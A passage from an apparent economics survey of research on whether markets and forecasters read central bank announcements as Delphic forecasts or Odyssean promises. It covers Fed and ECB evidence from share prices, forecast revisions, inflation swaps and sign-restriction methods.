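| Unemployment forecast, percentage points | +0.05 (0.03) | −0.03 (0.05) |

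All five responses changed sign. People treated lower expected rates as bad news while the Committee described only the outlook, and as good news once it added guidance about policy. When Lunsford combined the two periods, the share price responses largely cancelled out and were no longer statistically significant. This may explain why earlier researchers found so little effect of the path factor on shares.

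The change in share prices does not depend on a single meeting. Without March 2001, the largest surprise, the estimate for the first period becomes smaller and too imprecise to distinguish from zero, but the difference between the periods remains significant at the 1 percent level. The difference in growth forecasts is significant at the 5 percent level, but the differences for inflation and unemployment could easily be due to chance.

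The results support a Delphic reading of the first period more strongly than an Odyssean reading of the second. It is hard to explain why share prices would fall along with expected interest rates unless people had become more pessimistic about the economy. But share prices can rise when expected rates fall under either reading. Changes in the economic forecasts would be better evidence, but none of the three forecasts changed by a statistically significant amount in the second period.

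Lunsford also does not call the new language Odyssean, because it lacked a strong commitment. Most of it was far from a promise of low rates. His appendix shows that only 4 of the 23 statements contained the phrase "considerable period". In 13 of them the Committee wrote that it could remove accommodation at a pace "likely to be measured", meaning that it would probably raise its rate slowly. It did raise the rate at 16 of the 23 meetings, by a quarter of a point each time. The test therefore compares statements about the economy with statements about the economy and policy, and the second group came mostly when rates were rising. The Committee did not promise in either period to hold the rate at the lower bound through a recovery.

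Other things changed in 2003 too. The first period included a recession, while most of the second was a steady expansion. Lunsford found that the average surprise in the current rate shrank from 0.046 percentage points to 0.006. His formal test placed the break at the August 2003 meeting, even after he allowed for the state of the economy. This supports his claim that the language mattered, but he had only one change of language to study, so he could not completely separate its effect from that of the recovery.

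### Classification by machine

Researchers who classify many statements usually use software, and the results depend on the labels they choose. Hansen and McMahon (2015), in *Shocking language*, used computational linguistics to separate what the Fed wrote about economic conditions from its guidance on future decisions. They found that the guidance affected markets and the economy more, though neither had a particularly strong effect. Their categories, which are close to Lunsford's, separate texts by subject, so a forecast of the policy rate and a promise about it would both count as guidance. Other researchers, whose work Lunsford reviews, scored the tone of statements by whether rates seemed likely to rise or fall. These scores can't distinguish Delphic from Odyssean statements, because both can imply the same path for rates.

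The labels "Delphic" and "Odyssean" do not always have their original meaning. *Economic Policy Taxonomy* (Sadykhov, Goodell and Treleaven, 2025) classifies economic policies by hand and defines Odyssean guidance as explicit guidance that a bank gives through "forecasts and future intentions". It defines Delphic guidance as implied and "less-binding", and says it may lack specific details. Under these definitions, the Fed's August 2011 statement would probably be Odyssean because it gives a date. Campbell and colleagues would call an explicit forecast Delphic, however detailed it was. A language model trained on examples labeled with the 2025 definitions would learn to detect precision rather than commitment, so its output would not be a valid test of the original theory of Odyssean guidance.

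A language model could probably answer most of the five questions well, since the subject, the verb and the conditions for ending are in the text. It could also flag a departure from the policy rule if the bank named one. If the bank did not, as in all seven statements above, the model would need an estimate of the rule and the forecasts available on that day. Its answer could still depend on which estimate it used, as the answer does for the thresholds of December 2012.

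## Testing how forecasters read an announcement

Professional forecasters publish new numbers every month, so researchers can measure how an announcement changed their forecasts without having to interpret its wording. When an announcement lowers expected interest rates, forecasters should raise their unemployment forecasts if they read it as Delphic and lower them if they read it as Odyssean. Before 2008, they revised their forecasts, on average, in the direction expected from a Delphic reading. Economists still disagree about why, and some doubt that the forecasters were responding to the Fed at all.

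### Measuring the surprise

The usual procedure, from a 2005 paper by Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson, starts with the change in the prices of five futures contracts, which cover the period from the current month to about a year ahead. The current-month contract needs a correction because it pays out according to the average rate over the whole month. If the Fed unexpectedly cuts its rate by 0.3 percentage points with ten days of a 30-day month left, the average falls by only 0.1 points, so the researcher multiplies the change by three.

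The five expected rates tend to move together. Campbell and colleagues report that two numbers for each announcement explained more than 90 percent of the variation in the 2005 data. Gürkaynak, Sack and Swanson chose the two numbers so that one, the target factor, accounts for most of the surprise in the current rate. The other, the path factor, does not affect the current rate and is uncorrelated with the target factor.

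In a simplified example with invented numbers, a 1-point surprise in the current rate has usually come, over many announcements, with a 0.4-point change in the rate investors expect a year ahead. The Fed then cuts its rate by 0.05 points more than investors expected, and the rate they expect a year ahead falls by 0.20 points. The surprise cut would normally explain 0.02 points of that fall. The other 0.18 points are the path surprise, which investors must have inferred from something else in the announcement.

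The largest path surprise in the 2005 paper's data came on 28 January 2004. The Fed left its rate unchanged but replaced the phrase "considerable period" with a statement that it could "be patient" in removing its accommodation. Investors concluded that rate increases would begin sooner than they had thought.

### Comparing surprises with forecasts

The forecasts come from *Blue Chip Economic Indicators*, a newsletter that surveys about 50 forecasters in the first few days of each month and publishes the average of their answers. Researchers take the last survey before an announcement and the first one after it, and calculate how far the average forecast has moved. They then estimate:

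$$\Delta F = \alpha + \beta\,T + \gamma\,P + e$$

Here Δ*F* is the revision of a forecast, *T* is the target factor, *P* is the path factor, and *e* is everything else that moved the forecast that month. γ is how much the forecast changes when the expected path of rates rises by one point. If the Fed has simply become stricter, γ should be positive for unemployment and negative for inflation. If forecasters read the announcement as Delphic, both signs should be reversed.

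Campbell and colleagues found the Delphic pattern in data from February 1994 to June 2007. Unemployment forecasts were 0.08 to 0.19 basis points lower when the path surprise was one basis point (a hundredth of a percentage point) higher. The table converts their estimates to a path surprise of +10 basis points. All figures are in basis points, with standard errors in brackets.

| Forecast for | Unemployment | Inflation |
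|---|---|---|
| Current quarter | −0.8 (0.7) | +5.7 (3.1) |
| Next quarter | −1.6 (0.8) | +1.2 (1.2) |
| Two quarters ahead | −1.6 (0.9) | −0.4 (1.6) |
| Three quarters ahead | −1.9 (0.8) | +2.7 (2.5) |

The changes are small. The largest unemployment estimate is about 0.02 percentage points. Two of the unemployment estimates are statistically significant at the 5 percent level and another at the 10 percent level, but only one of the inflation estimates is significant even at the 10 percent level.

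The two factors together explained between 1 and 4 percent of the variation in forecast revisions. Campbell and colleagues expected a low figure, because *e* contains all the other economic news of the month. The regression will attribute some of that news's effect to the Fed only if the news is related to the Fed's surprises.

Their longer sample, which starts in 1990, shows a hint of this problem. The target factor had the stronger effect in that sample, and unemployment forecasts fell by about 2 to 3 basis points when the current rate was 10 basis points higher than expected. That effect disappeared once they dropped the first four years. Before February 1994, the Fed did not announce its decisions, and it sometimes acted on the day the government released employment figures. Campbell and colleagues measured price changes over whole days, so their target factor may have included investors'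 response to those figures.

Campbell and colleagues also tried a measure that does not depend on announcement days. They estimated a policy rule on data from 1996 to 2007, put private forecasts of unemployment and inflation into it, and compared the resulting rates with those that investors expected. The difference measures how far investors expected the Fed to depart from the rule, whether they learned this from a statement, a speech or testimony. News of a departure toward higher rates was again associated with lower unemployment forecasts and higher inflation forecasts. They suggest that the Fed departed from its rule when fresh news caught it "behind the curve", and that it reacted more strongly to sudden weakness than to weakness it had foreseen a year earlier. If so, the forecasters were responding to the same news as the Fed.

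The Fed relied heavily on guidance during the financial crisis, but the estimates from that period are too imprecise to provide a better test. Campbell and colleagues used 39 announcements from August 2007 to December 2011, of which only the last four gave a date. They left out the announcement of 18 March 2009, when the Fed announced large bond purchases and the ten-year yield fell by 51 basis points while the path factor rose by 32. They estimated that a path surprise of +10 basis points changed the forecast for unemployment three quarters ahead by +1.5, with a standard error of 7.3, which is consistent with a large effect in either direction. With that much noise, they would have needed roughly 2,300 announcements, or nearly 300 years of regular meetings, to detect an effect as small as the −1.9 in the table.

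### Using the Fed's own forecasts

In 2012, Campbell and colleagues favored the explanation that forecasters learned something new about the economy from the Fed's announcements, but they had not checked whether the Fed knew anything that forecasters did not. In *Forward Guidance and Macroeconomic Outcomes Since the Financial Crisis*, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2016) checked this using the Greenbook, a set of forecasts that the Fed's staff prepares before each scheduled meeting and the Fed releases only five years later. They subtracted the latest Blue Chip averages from the Greenbook's forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment for the current quarter and the next four, and treated the differences as the Fed's private information.

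They condensed these 15 differences into six factors and used them in two steps. First, they estimated how far the six factors, from the current meeting and the previous one, could account for the change on announcement days in the interest rate that investors expected four quarters ahead. The factors explained 23 percent of its variation. Campbell and colleagues called the explained part of the surprise, *D*, its Delphic component, and kept the rest, *R*, separate. In the second step they estimated how forecasters had responded to each part:

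$$\Delta F = \alpha + \gamma_D D + \gamma_R R + e$$

The table gives their results for unemployment forecasts, in basis points, for a rise of 10 basis points in the expected rate.

| Forecast for | Whole surprise | Delphic part | The rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next quarter | −2.1 | −8.8 | −0.1 |
| Two quarters ahead | −1.9 | −10.8 | +0.9 |
| Three quarters ahead | −1.7 | −12.8 | +1.6 |
| Four quarters ahead | −1.8 | −11.8 | +1.2 |

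All four estimates for the Delphic part are significant at the 1 percent level, and none for the rest is significant. Growth forecasts showed a similar contrast. Splitting the surprise also raised the share of variation in unemployment forecasts that the regression explained, from 2–5 percent to about 20 percent. In the published version of the paper, which kept the same title, Campbell, Fisher and colleagues (2017) attributed the puzzling responses "entirely" to Delphic guidance.

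The remaining part of the surprise accounts for more than three quarters of the surprise's variation, and the paper leaves open whether this part includes successful Odyssean guidance. Its effect on forecasts of unemployment two or more quarters ahead has the sign expected if forecasters believed a promise, but the effect is too small to distinguish from zero. The remaining part could also reflect what the Fed knew about the more distant future, which forecasts for the next few quarters do not cover.

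The Delphic part may not be private information. The Blue Chip survey that Campbell and colleagues compared with a Greenbook could be about five weeks older, so the difference between them also includes public news from those weeks. In a footnote of the draft, they write that this should make an effect of private information harder to find. That would be true if investors knew how the Fed would respond to public news, because such news would then cause no surprise on the day of the announcement.

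The other reason is that information from the previous meeting explained the surprises better than information from the current one. Campbell and colleagues think Committee members need time to absorb what the staff tell them. But regular meetings are six to eight weeks apart, and by the next one much of what the staff knew could have become public.

### News that reached everyone

Eric Swanson, who helped devise the method in 2005, later became one of the main critics of this use of it. Bauer and Swanson (2023), in *An Alternative Explanation for the "Fed Information Effect"*, point out that other economic news arrives between the two surveys. Forecasters answer the first survey at the beginning of the month. The government usually publishes its employment report on the first Friday, and figures for prices and retail sales follow in the second week. The Fed's announcement comes on the 17th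 on average, and the next survey two weeks after that.

If the employment report is bad, forecasters raise their forecasts of unemployment and the Fed becomes more likely to cut its interest rate. If the Fed then cuts by more than investors expected, the surprise cut and the higher unemployment forecasts occur in the same month, even though nobody has learned anything about the economy from the Fed.

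This requires investors to have underestimated how strongly the Fed reacts. Bauer and Swanson describe the reaction with a simple model in which the Fed sets its rate at *ax* + ε. The state of the economy, *x*, is public, *a* is the strength of the Fed's usual response, and ε is a deviation that nobody could have foreseen. Investors don't know *a* and use their own estimate, *â*. The surprise is therefore:

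$$\text{surprise} = (a - \hat{a})\,x + \varepsilon$$

Suppose bad news makes *x* equal to −1, the Fed's true *a* is 0.5, and investors think it is 0.3. Investors expect a rate cut of 0.3 points, but the Fed cuts by 0.5, so the surprise is −0.2. When the news is good, the surprise is positive for the same reason. Investors could make this mistake for years if the Fed kept becoming more responsive, and Bauer and Swanson cite evidence that it did.

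The regression of forecasts on surprises then gives a biased answer. Leaving the target factor aside, the estimate of γ will be close to:

$$\gamma + \delta\,\frac{\operatorname{cov}(P, N)}{\operatorname{var}(P)}$$

Here *N* is the news that the regression leaves out, and δ is its effect on the forecast. Good news lowers unemployment forecasts, so δ is negative. Good news also tends to come before positive path surprises, so its covariance with them is positive. The bias is therefore negative. If it is large enough, unemployment forecasts will seem to fall when the Fed tightens policy, whatever the true effect of tightening.

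Bauer and Swanson found a pattern of this kind in earlier results by Emi Nakamura and Jón Steinsson, who had reported that growth forecasts rose when the Fed was unexpectedly strict. That finding rested on 120 announcements between 1995 and 2014. Of the eight that contributed most to it, four came in months when the economy was clearly weakening, such as March 2001 and January 2008, and four came when it was strengthening, including the "patient" announcement of January 2004.

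They then tested the idea on the 217 months between January 1990 and June 2019 that had a usable announcement. Their measures of news included the employment, growth and inflation figures, each compared with what investors had expected, and the changes in share and commodity prices over the 13 weeks before the announcement. This news explained 64 percent of the variation in revisions to unemployment forecasts and 15 percent of the variation in path surprises. The second result is more surprising because investors already had the information and should have used it. After a 10 percent rise in share prices, the Fed's announcement tended to raise the expected path of rates by about 1.5 basis points more than investors had allowed for.

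Finally, Bauer and Swanson repeated the original regression with the news added. Campbell and colleagues had planned a similar step in the 2016 draft. The table shows Bauer and Swanson's estimates of how a path surprise of +10 basis points changed the average forecast for the next three quarters, in basis points.

| Forecast | Without the news | With the news |
|---|---|---|
| Unemployment | −2.4 (1.5) | +1.7 (1.0) |
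| Growth | +1.4 (2.3) | −3.7 (1.9) |
| Inflation | +0.8 (1.3) | −2.1 (1.1) |

All three signs change to what one would expect if the Fed had simply tightened policy. On these figures, the bias in the unemployment estimate was about −4 basis points, more than twice the size of the effect it concealed. The new estimates are still imprecise, and only the one for growth is close to significance at the 5 percent level. When Bauer and Swanson combine the target and path factors into a single measure, a surprise tightening of 10 basis points raises unemployment forecasts by 3.3 basis points and lowers growth forecasts by 5.9, both significant at the 5 percent level. They accept that the Fed may still reveal some information, as long as the effect of that information is smaller than the ordinary effect of the policy.

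Both sides find that the puzzle disappears after they take out whatever reflects the state of the economy. Campbell and colleagues removed the part of the surprise that they could trace to the Greenbook, and the remainder had an effect of +0.9 to +1.6 on unemployment forecasts beyond the next quarter. Bauer and Swanson controlled for public news and estimated an effect of +1.7. The two sides disagree about where forecasters learned about the state of the economy. If they learned about it from the Fed, they read its announcement as Delphic, but if they learned about it from the newspapers two weeks earlier, we can infer little from their revisions about how they read the announcement.

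### Asking the forecasters

In July 2019, Bauer and Swanson also wrote to the chief economists of all 52 firms in the Blue Chip survey and asked how they revised their forecasts when the Fed surprised them. They received 36 replies.

If the policy rate were unexpectedly high, 18 of the 36 forecasters would lower their growth forecast, 13 would leave it alone, and none would raise it. The other 5 said it depended on other circumstances. For surprises in the wording of the statement, where forward guidance usually appears, 15 would lower their forecast, 16 would leave it alone, and none would raise it. The answers for an unexpectedly low rate were the mirror image, so none of these forecasters routinely becomes more pessimistic because the Fed eases more than expected.

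The Fed also publishes economic forecasts four times a year. These are openly Delphic, and an audience that valued the Fed's knowledge would pay attention to them. But 24 of the 34 who answered this question said they did not revise their forecasts in response. Four would move their growth forecast toward the Fed's if the two were far apart. One respondent called the Fed's forecasting ability "pretty poor".

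Forecasters sell their forecasts, so they may not like to admit that they learn from someone else's. Bauer and Swanson mention this risk, though they had promised confidentiality and were not clients. The record of one firm, Macroeconomic Advisers, supports the survey's findings. The firm updates its estimate of growth for the current and next quarter almost daily, and between 2002 and the time of the study it never changed the estimate because of a Fed announcement. The same firm called the August 2011 guidance "very effective", which is consistent with its record because a promise about 2013 might have little effect on growth within six months.

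A more serious limit of the survey as evidence about promises is that its questions were about surprises in general, and were asked more than three years after the Fed had raised its rate from the lower bound. Several respondents said that an unexpected decision was probably a mistake that the Fed would later have to reverse, so they would not change their growth forecast. Someone who expects the Fed to reverse a surprise rate increase might view a public commitment differently, because a commitment is supposed to rule out an early reversal.

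### Share prices and the Fed's track record

Share prices respond within minutes, so their response can be measured before other news arrives during the month. Bauer and Swanson examined the ten announcements that contributed most to Nakamura and Steinsson's result. If the Fed had revealed good news about the economy whenever it tightened, shares should have fallen less than usual after these announcements, or even risen. In the half hour around these ten, a surprise of +10 basis points lowered share prices by 0.80 percent, compared with 0.71 percent for the other 110 announcements.

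This rules out the idea that investors generally welcomed the ten surprises as good news, but it is weaker evidence against a moderate information effect. The standard errors are about 0.19 percentage points in both groups, so the true response to the ten announcements could have been about 0.4 points milder than the response to the others.

The exception among the ten was March 2001, when share prices and expected rates fell together. Many investors had hoped for a cut of 0.75 percentage points, but the Fed cut by 0.5. Shares dropped, and the expected path of rates fell because investors thought the Fed would have to cut further in the following months. Bauer and Swanson argue that investors were disappointed with the policy and had learned nothing about the Fed's view of the economy, although the joint fall looks like a Delphic reading. The same meeting strongly influences Lunsford's finding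 that shares fell with the expected path between 2000 and 2003. Bauer and Swanson attribute the apparent information effect of those years to the Fed's response to a worsening economy in early 2001 and an improving one in mid-2003.

Bauer and Swanson also question whether the Fed has much information to reveal. Christina and David Romer argued in 2000 that the Fed forecast inflation better than private forecasters did, but their data covered 1980 to 1991, and later work traced the advantage to the sharp fall in inflation at the start of that period. For 1990 to 2013, Bauer and Swanson found that the Fed's Greenbook forecasts and the Blue Chip average were about equally accurate. Over the current quarter and the next three, the typical error for unemployment was 0.42 percentage points for both. For growth, it was 1.64 points for the Fed and 1.60 for Blue Chip. The Fed was clearly better only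 at estimating inflation in the current quarter.

Two forecasts can be equally accurate even if each draws on information that the other lacks. Bauer and Swanson reply that the Fed reads the Blue Chip forecasts, so if it also had private information, it should forecast better than Blue Chip does. But their own results leave some room for doubt. When they used both forecasts to predict current-quarter unemployment, the best combination gave the Fed's Greenbook a weight of 0.41 and Blue Chip 0.58, both well above zero. Each forecast therefore seems to have contained something that the other lacked. Part of this may come from timing, because sometimes the survey was more recent and sometimes the Greenbook was.

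### Replies and later tests

Defenders of the information effect have replied that the Fed knows more than an individual forecaster, even if the average of 50 forecasts is as good as its own. They also point out that many forecasters in the survey revise their forecasts after an announcement. Of the 36 forecasters, 23 do, but 18 of those said they would revise in the conventional direction, so this is evidence only that forecasters pay attention to the Fed.

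Another objection to the idea that investors underestimate the Fed is that similar patterns appear in other countries, and it would be odd if investors all over the world misjudged their central banks in the same way. Movements in expected interest rates are also predictable around the release of inflation and employment figures, when investors have no new decision from which to learn about the Fed's habits. Misjudgment of the Fed is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation. Investors might be slow to absorb news of any kind.

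However, the regression is biased whenever news moves both the surprises and the forecasts, whatever the reason. Bauer and Swanson point this out themselves, so one can reject their account of investors' mistakes and still accept their second column of estimates. To restore the original result, a critic would have to show that the news should not be added to the regression. Adding it could be a mistake if forecasters had ignored a bad growth figure until the Fed drew their attention to it, because the regression would then attribute the Fed's effect to the figure. But the news predicted forecast revisions about equally well when Bauer and Swanson included months without an announcement, which suggests that forecasters respond to news without waiting for the Fed.

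An older test avoids part of the difficulty by looking at forecasts of particular statistics. In his keynote talk *The Past, Present, and Future of the Fed Information Effect*, Swanson recalls a 2004 study he wrote with Jon Faust and Jonathan Wright. They found that forecasts of upcoming data releases changed after other major economic news but not after Fed announcements. This is evidence against an information effect on beliefs about the next few weeks, but the Fed could still have influenced beliefs about the following year.

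Martinez and Sinclair argue in *When the Fed Reveals Its Hand* (2025, revised June 2026) that the economic projections the Fed publishes at every other meeting are a key source of the information in policy surprises. In their model, the projections make surprises larger at the meetings where they appear and steady people's expectations at the meetings in between. Their argument is hard to reconcile with the 24 forecasters who said they ignored the projections, unless investors use the projections more than forecasters do. The projections also show the interest rates that Committee members consider appropriate, so a larger surprise doesn't necessarily mean that people have changed their minds about the economy.

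*Financial Market Effects of FOMC Communication* (Acosta, Ajello and colleagues, 2025) introduces a database that includes the press conferences after meetings, which affect most asset prices more than the statements do. When the Fed is unexpectedly strict, investors expect lower inflation, as measured by the gap between the yields of ordinary and inflation-protected government bonds. The prices of contracts that pay out according to companies' future dividends also fall, and both effects are greatest several years ahead. News of strong demand would have raised expected inflation, so on average investors do not seem to take a surprise mainly as news about demand, though they may take some announcements that way.

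### Few promises in the data

Most of these studies examine how people respond to any unexpected change in policy, and their data contain very few announcements that could count as promises. Campbell and colleagues looked for cases from 1996 to 2007 in which the Fed had given guidance about its rate more than a year ahead. They could think of only one concrete example, the "considerable period" of August 2003, which they considered Delphic because the Fed had based it on the outlook for inflation. The negative estimates for unemployment therefore come from a period in which the Fed hardly ever promised anything. They may show that forecasters interpreted unexpected changes in policy as news about the economy, if Bauer and Swanson are wrong about the cause, but they cannot show how forecasters would have interpreted a clear promise.

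Bauer and Swanson's data run to 2019 and include the Fed's date and threshold guidance of 2011 and 2012. But they estimate a single average response for all 217 months, so it mostly reflects ordinary meetings. A conventional sign would not prove that anyone had believed a promise either, because a surprise in their model also leads investors to revise their estimate of *a*, the strength of the Fed's usual response.

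A direct test would need several announcements in which a central bank plainly committed to depart from its rule, and forecasts collected in the days just before and after each one. The monthly surveys are too far apart for this, and none of the seven announcements examined earlier contains such a commitment in plain words.

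## Splitting a market reaction into forecast and promise

With market prices, analysts don't have to assume that investors read an announcement in only one way. The same statement can make investors gloomier about the economy and persuade them that the central bank will keep policy looser than usual. Both kinds of news lower expected interest rates, but the first lowers expected inflation and the second raises it. An analyst who knows how far expected interest rates and expected inflation have moved can try to estimate how much of each kind of news the announcement carried.

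### A worked example

The numbers here are hypothetical. After an announcement, the interest rate that investors expect a year ahead falls by 8 basis points, and the inflation they expect falls by 1. Let *D* be the part of the fall in expected rates that comes from a gloomier outlook, and *O* the part that comes from an expected departure from the policy rule. Each basis point of Odyssean news raises expected inflation by *a*, and each basis point of Delphic news lowers it by *b*. Then:

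$$O + D = 8$$

$$aO - bD = -1$$

If *a* and *b* are both 0.5, the split is 3 points Odyssean and 5 Delphic. If *a* is 1 and *b* is 0.25, the split is 0.8 points Odyssean and 7.2 Delphic. The analyst knows from theory only that *a* and *b* are positive, which economists call a sign restriction. Both pairs of numbers satisfy it, so the sign restriction alone leaves a range of possible splits.

Data from many announcements help, but they don't give a single answer. Suppose that changes in expected inflation have typically been half as large as changes in expected rates, and uncorrelated with them. Suppose also that the two kinds of news are uncorrelated with each other. The analyst then has three measurements, the variance of each price and the covariance between them, but four unknowns: *a*, *b*, and the variance of each kind of news. The analyst therefore has to assume something more, such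 as the share of the variance in expected rates that is due to Odyssean news.

| Assumed Odyssean share | *a* | *b* | Odyssean part | Delphic part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 7.2 |
| 50 percent | 0.5 | 0.5 | 3.0 | 5.0 |
| 80 percent | 0.25 | 1 | 5.6 | 2.4 |

All three rows fit the same history equally well. They disagree about whether investors mainly heard a forecast or a promise.

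### The European Central Bank from 2002 to 2016

Andrade and Ferroni (2021), in *Delphic and odyssean monetary policy shocks*, applied this idea to the ECB. The bank published its decision at 1:45 p.m., and its president held a press conference from 2:30 to about 3:30. Andrade and Ferroni compared prices just before 1:35 with prices just after 3:50 for 169 scheduled meetings between January 2002 and January 2016.

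They used interest-rate swaps, contracts in which one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays whatever the short-term rate turns out to be. The fixed rate shows roughly what investors expect the short-term rate to be. They used swaps covering the next two years to calculate target and path factors like those in the American studies. When the path factor raised the one-year rate by 10 basis points, expected inflation over five years rose by 2.4 basis points and share prices hardly moved. This was puzzling because both should have fallen if investors had simply expected stricter policy.

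Andrade and Ferroni suspected that two kinds of news were offsetting each other. To separate them, they added the prices of inflation-linked swaps, in which one party pays a fixed rate and the other pays actual inflation. These prices go back only to 2004, which left 135 meetings. They required both kinds of news to raise the one-year rate and leave the current month's rate unchanged. Delphic news also had to raise expected inflation over five years, and Odyssean news had to lower it.

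Many splits meet these conditions. Andrade and Ferroni explain in their appendix that they tried about 60 splits, spaced in small steps, and averaged those that met the sign conditions. The average summarizes the range reasonably well, but the true split could lie elsewhere in it.

The table restates their estimates for news that lowers the one-year rate by 10 basis points. Figures are in basis points except for share prices, with standard errors in brackets. Share prices are measured during the afternoon of the meeting and everything else over two days.

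| Change in | Delphic news | Odyssean news |
|---|---|---|
| Two-year interest rate | −15.9 (1.6) | −4.8 (2.5) |
| Expected inflation over two years | −15.1 (1.2) | +6.5 (1.1) |
| Expected inflation over five years | −8.6 (0.5) | +8.3 (0.8) |
| Two-year interest rate after inflation | −0.8 (1.7) | −11.4 (2.4) |
| Corporate bond yields | −8.4 (1.5) | −7.5 (2.6) |
| Share prices, percent | −0.2 (0.2) | +1.4 (0.3) |

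Andrade and Ferroni imposed the signs of the five-year inflation responses, so those signs are not evidence for the method. The signs of the two-year responses are weak evidence, since the two swap prices tend to move together. Corporate bonds and shares provide a better check. Companies' borrowing costs fell by less than the safe two-year rate after Delphic news, as one would expect if lenders had become more worried about the economy, and by more than that rate after Odyssean news. Shares clearly rose after Odyssean news, but their fall after Delphic news was too small to distinguish from zero.

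The two-year real interest rate also fits the theory, since only Odyssean news clearly lowered it. But the two-year nominal rate fell more than three times as much after Delphic news as after Odyssean news, so a central bank that judged its success by the nominal rate would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

Andrade and Ferroni then looked at forecasts from the Consensus Economics survey. Odyssean news of the same size raised the typical inflation forecast for the next year by 7.2 basis points (standard error 3.9) and the growth forecast by 5.4 (standard error 5.8). Delphic news lowered both, though neither effect was significant. When they used individual institutions' forecasts instead, all eight effects they estimated had the expected sign and six were significant.

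They also estimated that Odyssean news raising the rate expected a year ahead by 25 basis points lowered industrial production by about 1.5 percent and core inflation by 15 basis points over two years. These effects are comparable to those of an ordinary policy change and far smaller than those standard models predict for forward guidance.

It is less clear what investors learned from the Delphic news. At the 46 meetings where a comparison was possible, the news had no detectable relation to the ECB staff's published forecasts of inflation and growth. Andrade and Ferroni suggest that investors picked up information elsewhere, for example from the bank's assessment of the balance of risks, which it often revised between forecasts. That is plausible, but the Delphic label then rests on how prices moved rather than on any forecast that investors are known to have heard.

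### The change around the start of guidance

The ECB first gave forward guidance in July 2013, but Andrade and Ferroni divided their data at July 2012, when the ECB's deposit rate reached zero. Before then, a path factor that lowered the one-year rate by 10 basis points lowered expected inflation over five years by 2.8 basis points. Afterwards, it raised expected inflation by 6.9 basis points. Share prices barely responded in the earlier period but rose by 1.1 percent in the later one. This comparison uses the whole path factor, so it does not depend on the averaged split. It is the best evidence in the study that investors' predominant reading changed from Delphic to Odyssean.

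It is harder to establish whether the guidance caused the change. ECB presidents had often told the press that the bank never "pre-committed" itself. Andrade and Ferroni counted these denials and found that in years with more of them, Delphic news was larger relative to Odyssean news. The correlation was 0.85, but it is based on about a dozen yearly averages. The bank also largely dropped the phrase around the time its rate approached the lower bound, so the effect of the wording is hard to separate from the effect of having no room to cut.

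The July 2013 announcement itself carried an estimated −4.8 basis points of Odyssean news, which is large compared with the rest of the data. Yet the Governing Council had only said what it expected, and its statement was Delphic by the five questions about wording. So at least some investors seem to have expected easier policy than usual after a statement phrased as a forecast. They may not have heard a commitment, though, because the method counts any expected departure from the policy rule as Odyssean, even if nobody promised it and investors only inferred it from a change in the bank's attitude.

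### Share prices as the second price

Share prices can also serve as the second price, in place of inflation-linked swaps. Jarociński and Karadi (2018) used them in *Deconstructing Monetary Policy Surprises* because shares should fall when investors expect stricter policy. If shares fall when expected rates rise, Jarociński and Karadi attribute the movement to policy. If both rise, they attribute it to what they call central bank information, which is close to Delphic news.

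Jarociński and Karadi studied 240 Fed announcements from 1990 to 2016, using a half-hour window. Shares and expected rates moved in the same direction at about a third of them, compared with almost half of ECB announcements. One of their examples is 20 March 2001, when shares fell. They attribute the fall to the Fed's warning that day of "substantial risks that demand and production could remain soft", while Bauer and Swanson attribute it to disappointment with the size of the rate cut. The direction in which the two prices moved doesn't show which explanation is right.

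Later changes in output and prices, which Jarociński and Karadi left unrestricted, give their method some support. If shares had moved at random, the economy should have developed the same way after both kinds of announcement. After policy news that typically raised expected rates by 5 basis points and lowered shares by 0.42 percent, output fell by about 0.1 percent and the price level by about 0.05 percent. After good news about the economy, which typically raised expected rates by 3 basis points and shares by 0.28 percent, output and prices rose. The results hardly changed when Jarociński and Karadi also required expected inflation to move in the right direction.

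Still, share prices are a risky way to separate forecasts from promises. As the earlier illustration showed, a Delphic reader may value shares more highly because interest rates will stay low for longer. Andrade and Ferroni add that news about supply can lead the method to the wrong result. Suppose a central bank reveals that it expects rapid productivity growth. Investors then expect higher profits, lower inflation and therefore lower interest rates. Because shares rise while expected rates fall, the method counts this forecast as a change in policy. A method using inflation-linked swaps would classify it correctly. Jarociński and Karadi also measured expected rates only about three months ahead, and a promise about rates in two years' time would barely affect those.

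Their method, like the worked example, allows many splits that satisfy the sign restrictions. They report results for the whole range of permitted splits, weighting each equally. They also tried a cruder version, "poor man's sign restrictions", which counts each month's surprise entirely as policy or entirely as information. The two versions gave similar results for the economy, but the two measures of information had a correlation of only 0.54.

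Later researchers have dealt with the range in different ways, as *Spillovers of US Interest Rates* (2021) points out. One is to fix the missing share using the crude version. *International Spillovers of ECB Interest Rates* (2023) reports a calculation by Jarociński in which policy accounts for 68 percent of the variance of the ECB's interest-rate surprises. In *Borrowing Constraints in Emerging Markets* (2022), the corresponding figure for the Fed is 88 percent. In the worked example, the first figure would make 4.5 of the 8 basis points Odyssean, and the second would make 6.4. These answers are definite, but they depend on a rule that ignores mixed announcements, which are the reason for splitting the reaction.

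### Learning from the largest surprises

Jarociński has since developed a method that needs no assumptions about signs, presented in *Estimating the Fed's Unconventional Policy Shocks* (2022). It starts from the observation that markets usually barely react to the Fed but occasionally react very strongly. If each kind of news is usually tiny and sometimes huge, and different kinds arrive independently, then a very strong reaction is probably due to just one of them. Price changes on such a day therefore reflect that kind of news almost entirely, and an analyst can look for recurring patterns across many such days.

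He used the expected policy rate, two-year and ten-year government bond yields, and share prices around 241 Fed announcements from 1991 to 2019. The estimation produced four patterns, which he named after what they resembled. The table shows a typical surprise of each kind.

| Label given afterwards | Current policy rate, basis points | Two-year yield, basis points | Ten-year yield, basis points | Share prices, percent |
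|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary policy | +7.5 | +3.9 | +1.6 | −0.26 |
| Odyssean guidance | 0.0 | +4.3 | +3.4 | −0.43 |
| Asset purchases | 0.0 | −1.5 | +2.2 | +0.08 |
| Delphic guidance | 0.0 | +2.6 | +1.7 | +0.36 |

The patterns resemble those that other researchers had imposed in advance, which gives their assumptions some support. Odyssean news accounted for 44 percent of the variation in two-year yields and Delphic news for 15 percent. The method would fail if large surprises of different kinds always coincided, because no day would then show one pattern on its own. Jarociński allowed for some tendency for large surprises to coincide and obtained almost the same results.

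The patterns are easier to trust than the labels attached to them. In the data, "Odyssean guidance" means any news that moves yields and share prices in opposite directions without changing the current rate. Jarociński finds mostly Odyssean news in January 2004, when the Fed dropped the phrase "considerable period". The Fed made no promise that day, although investors may well have concluded that it would be stricter than they had thought.

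### Agreement on particular dates

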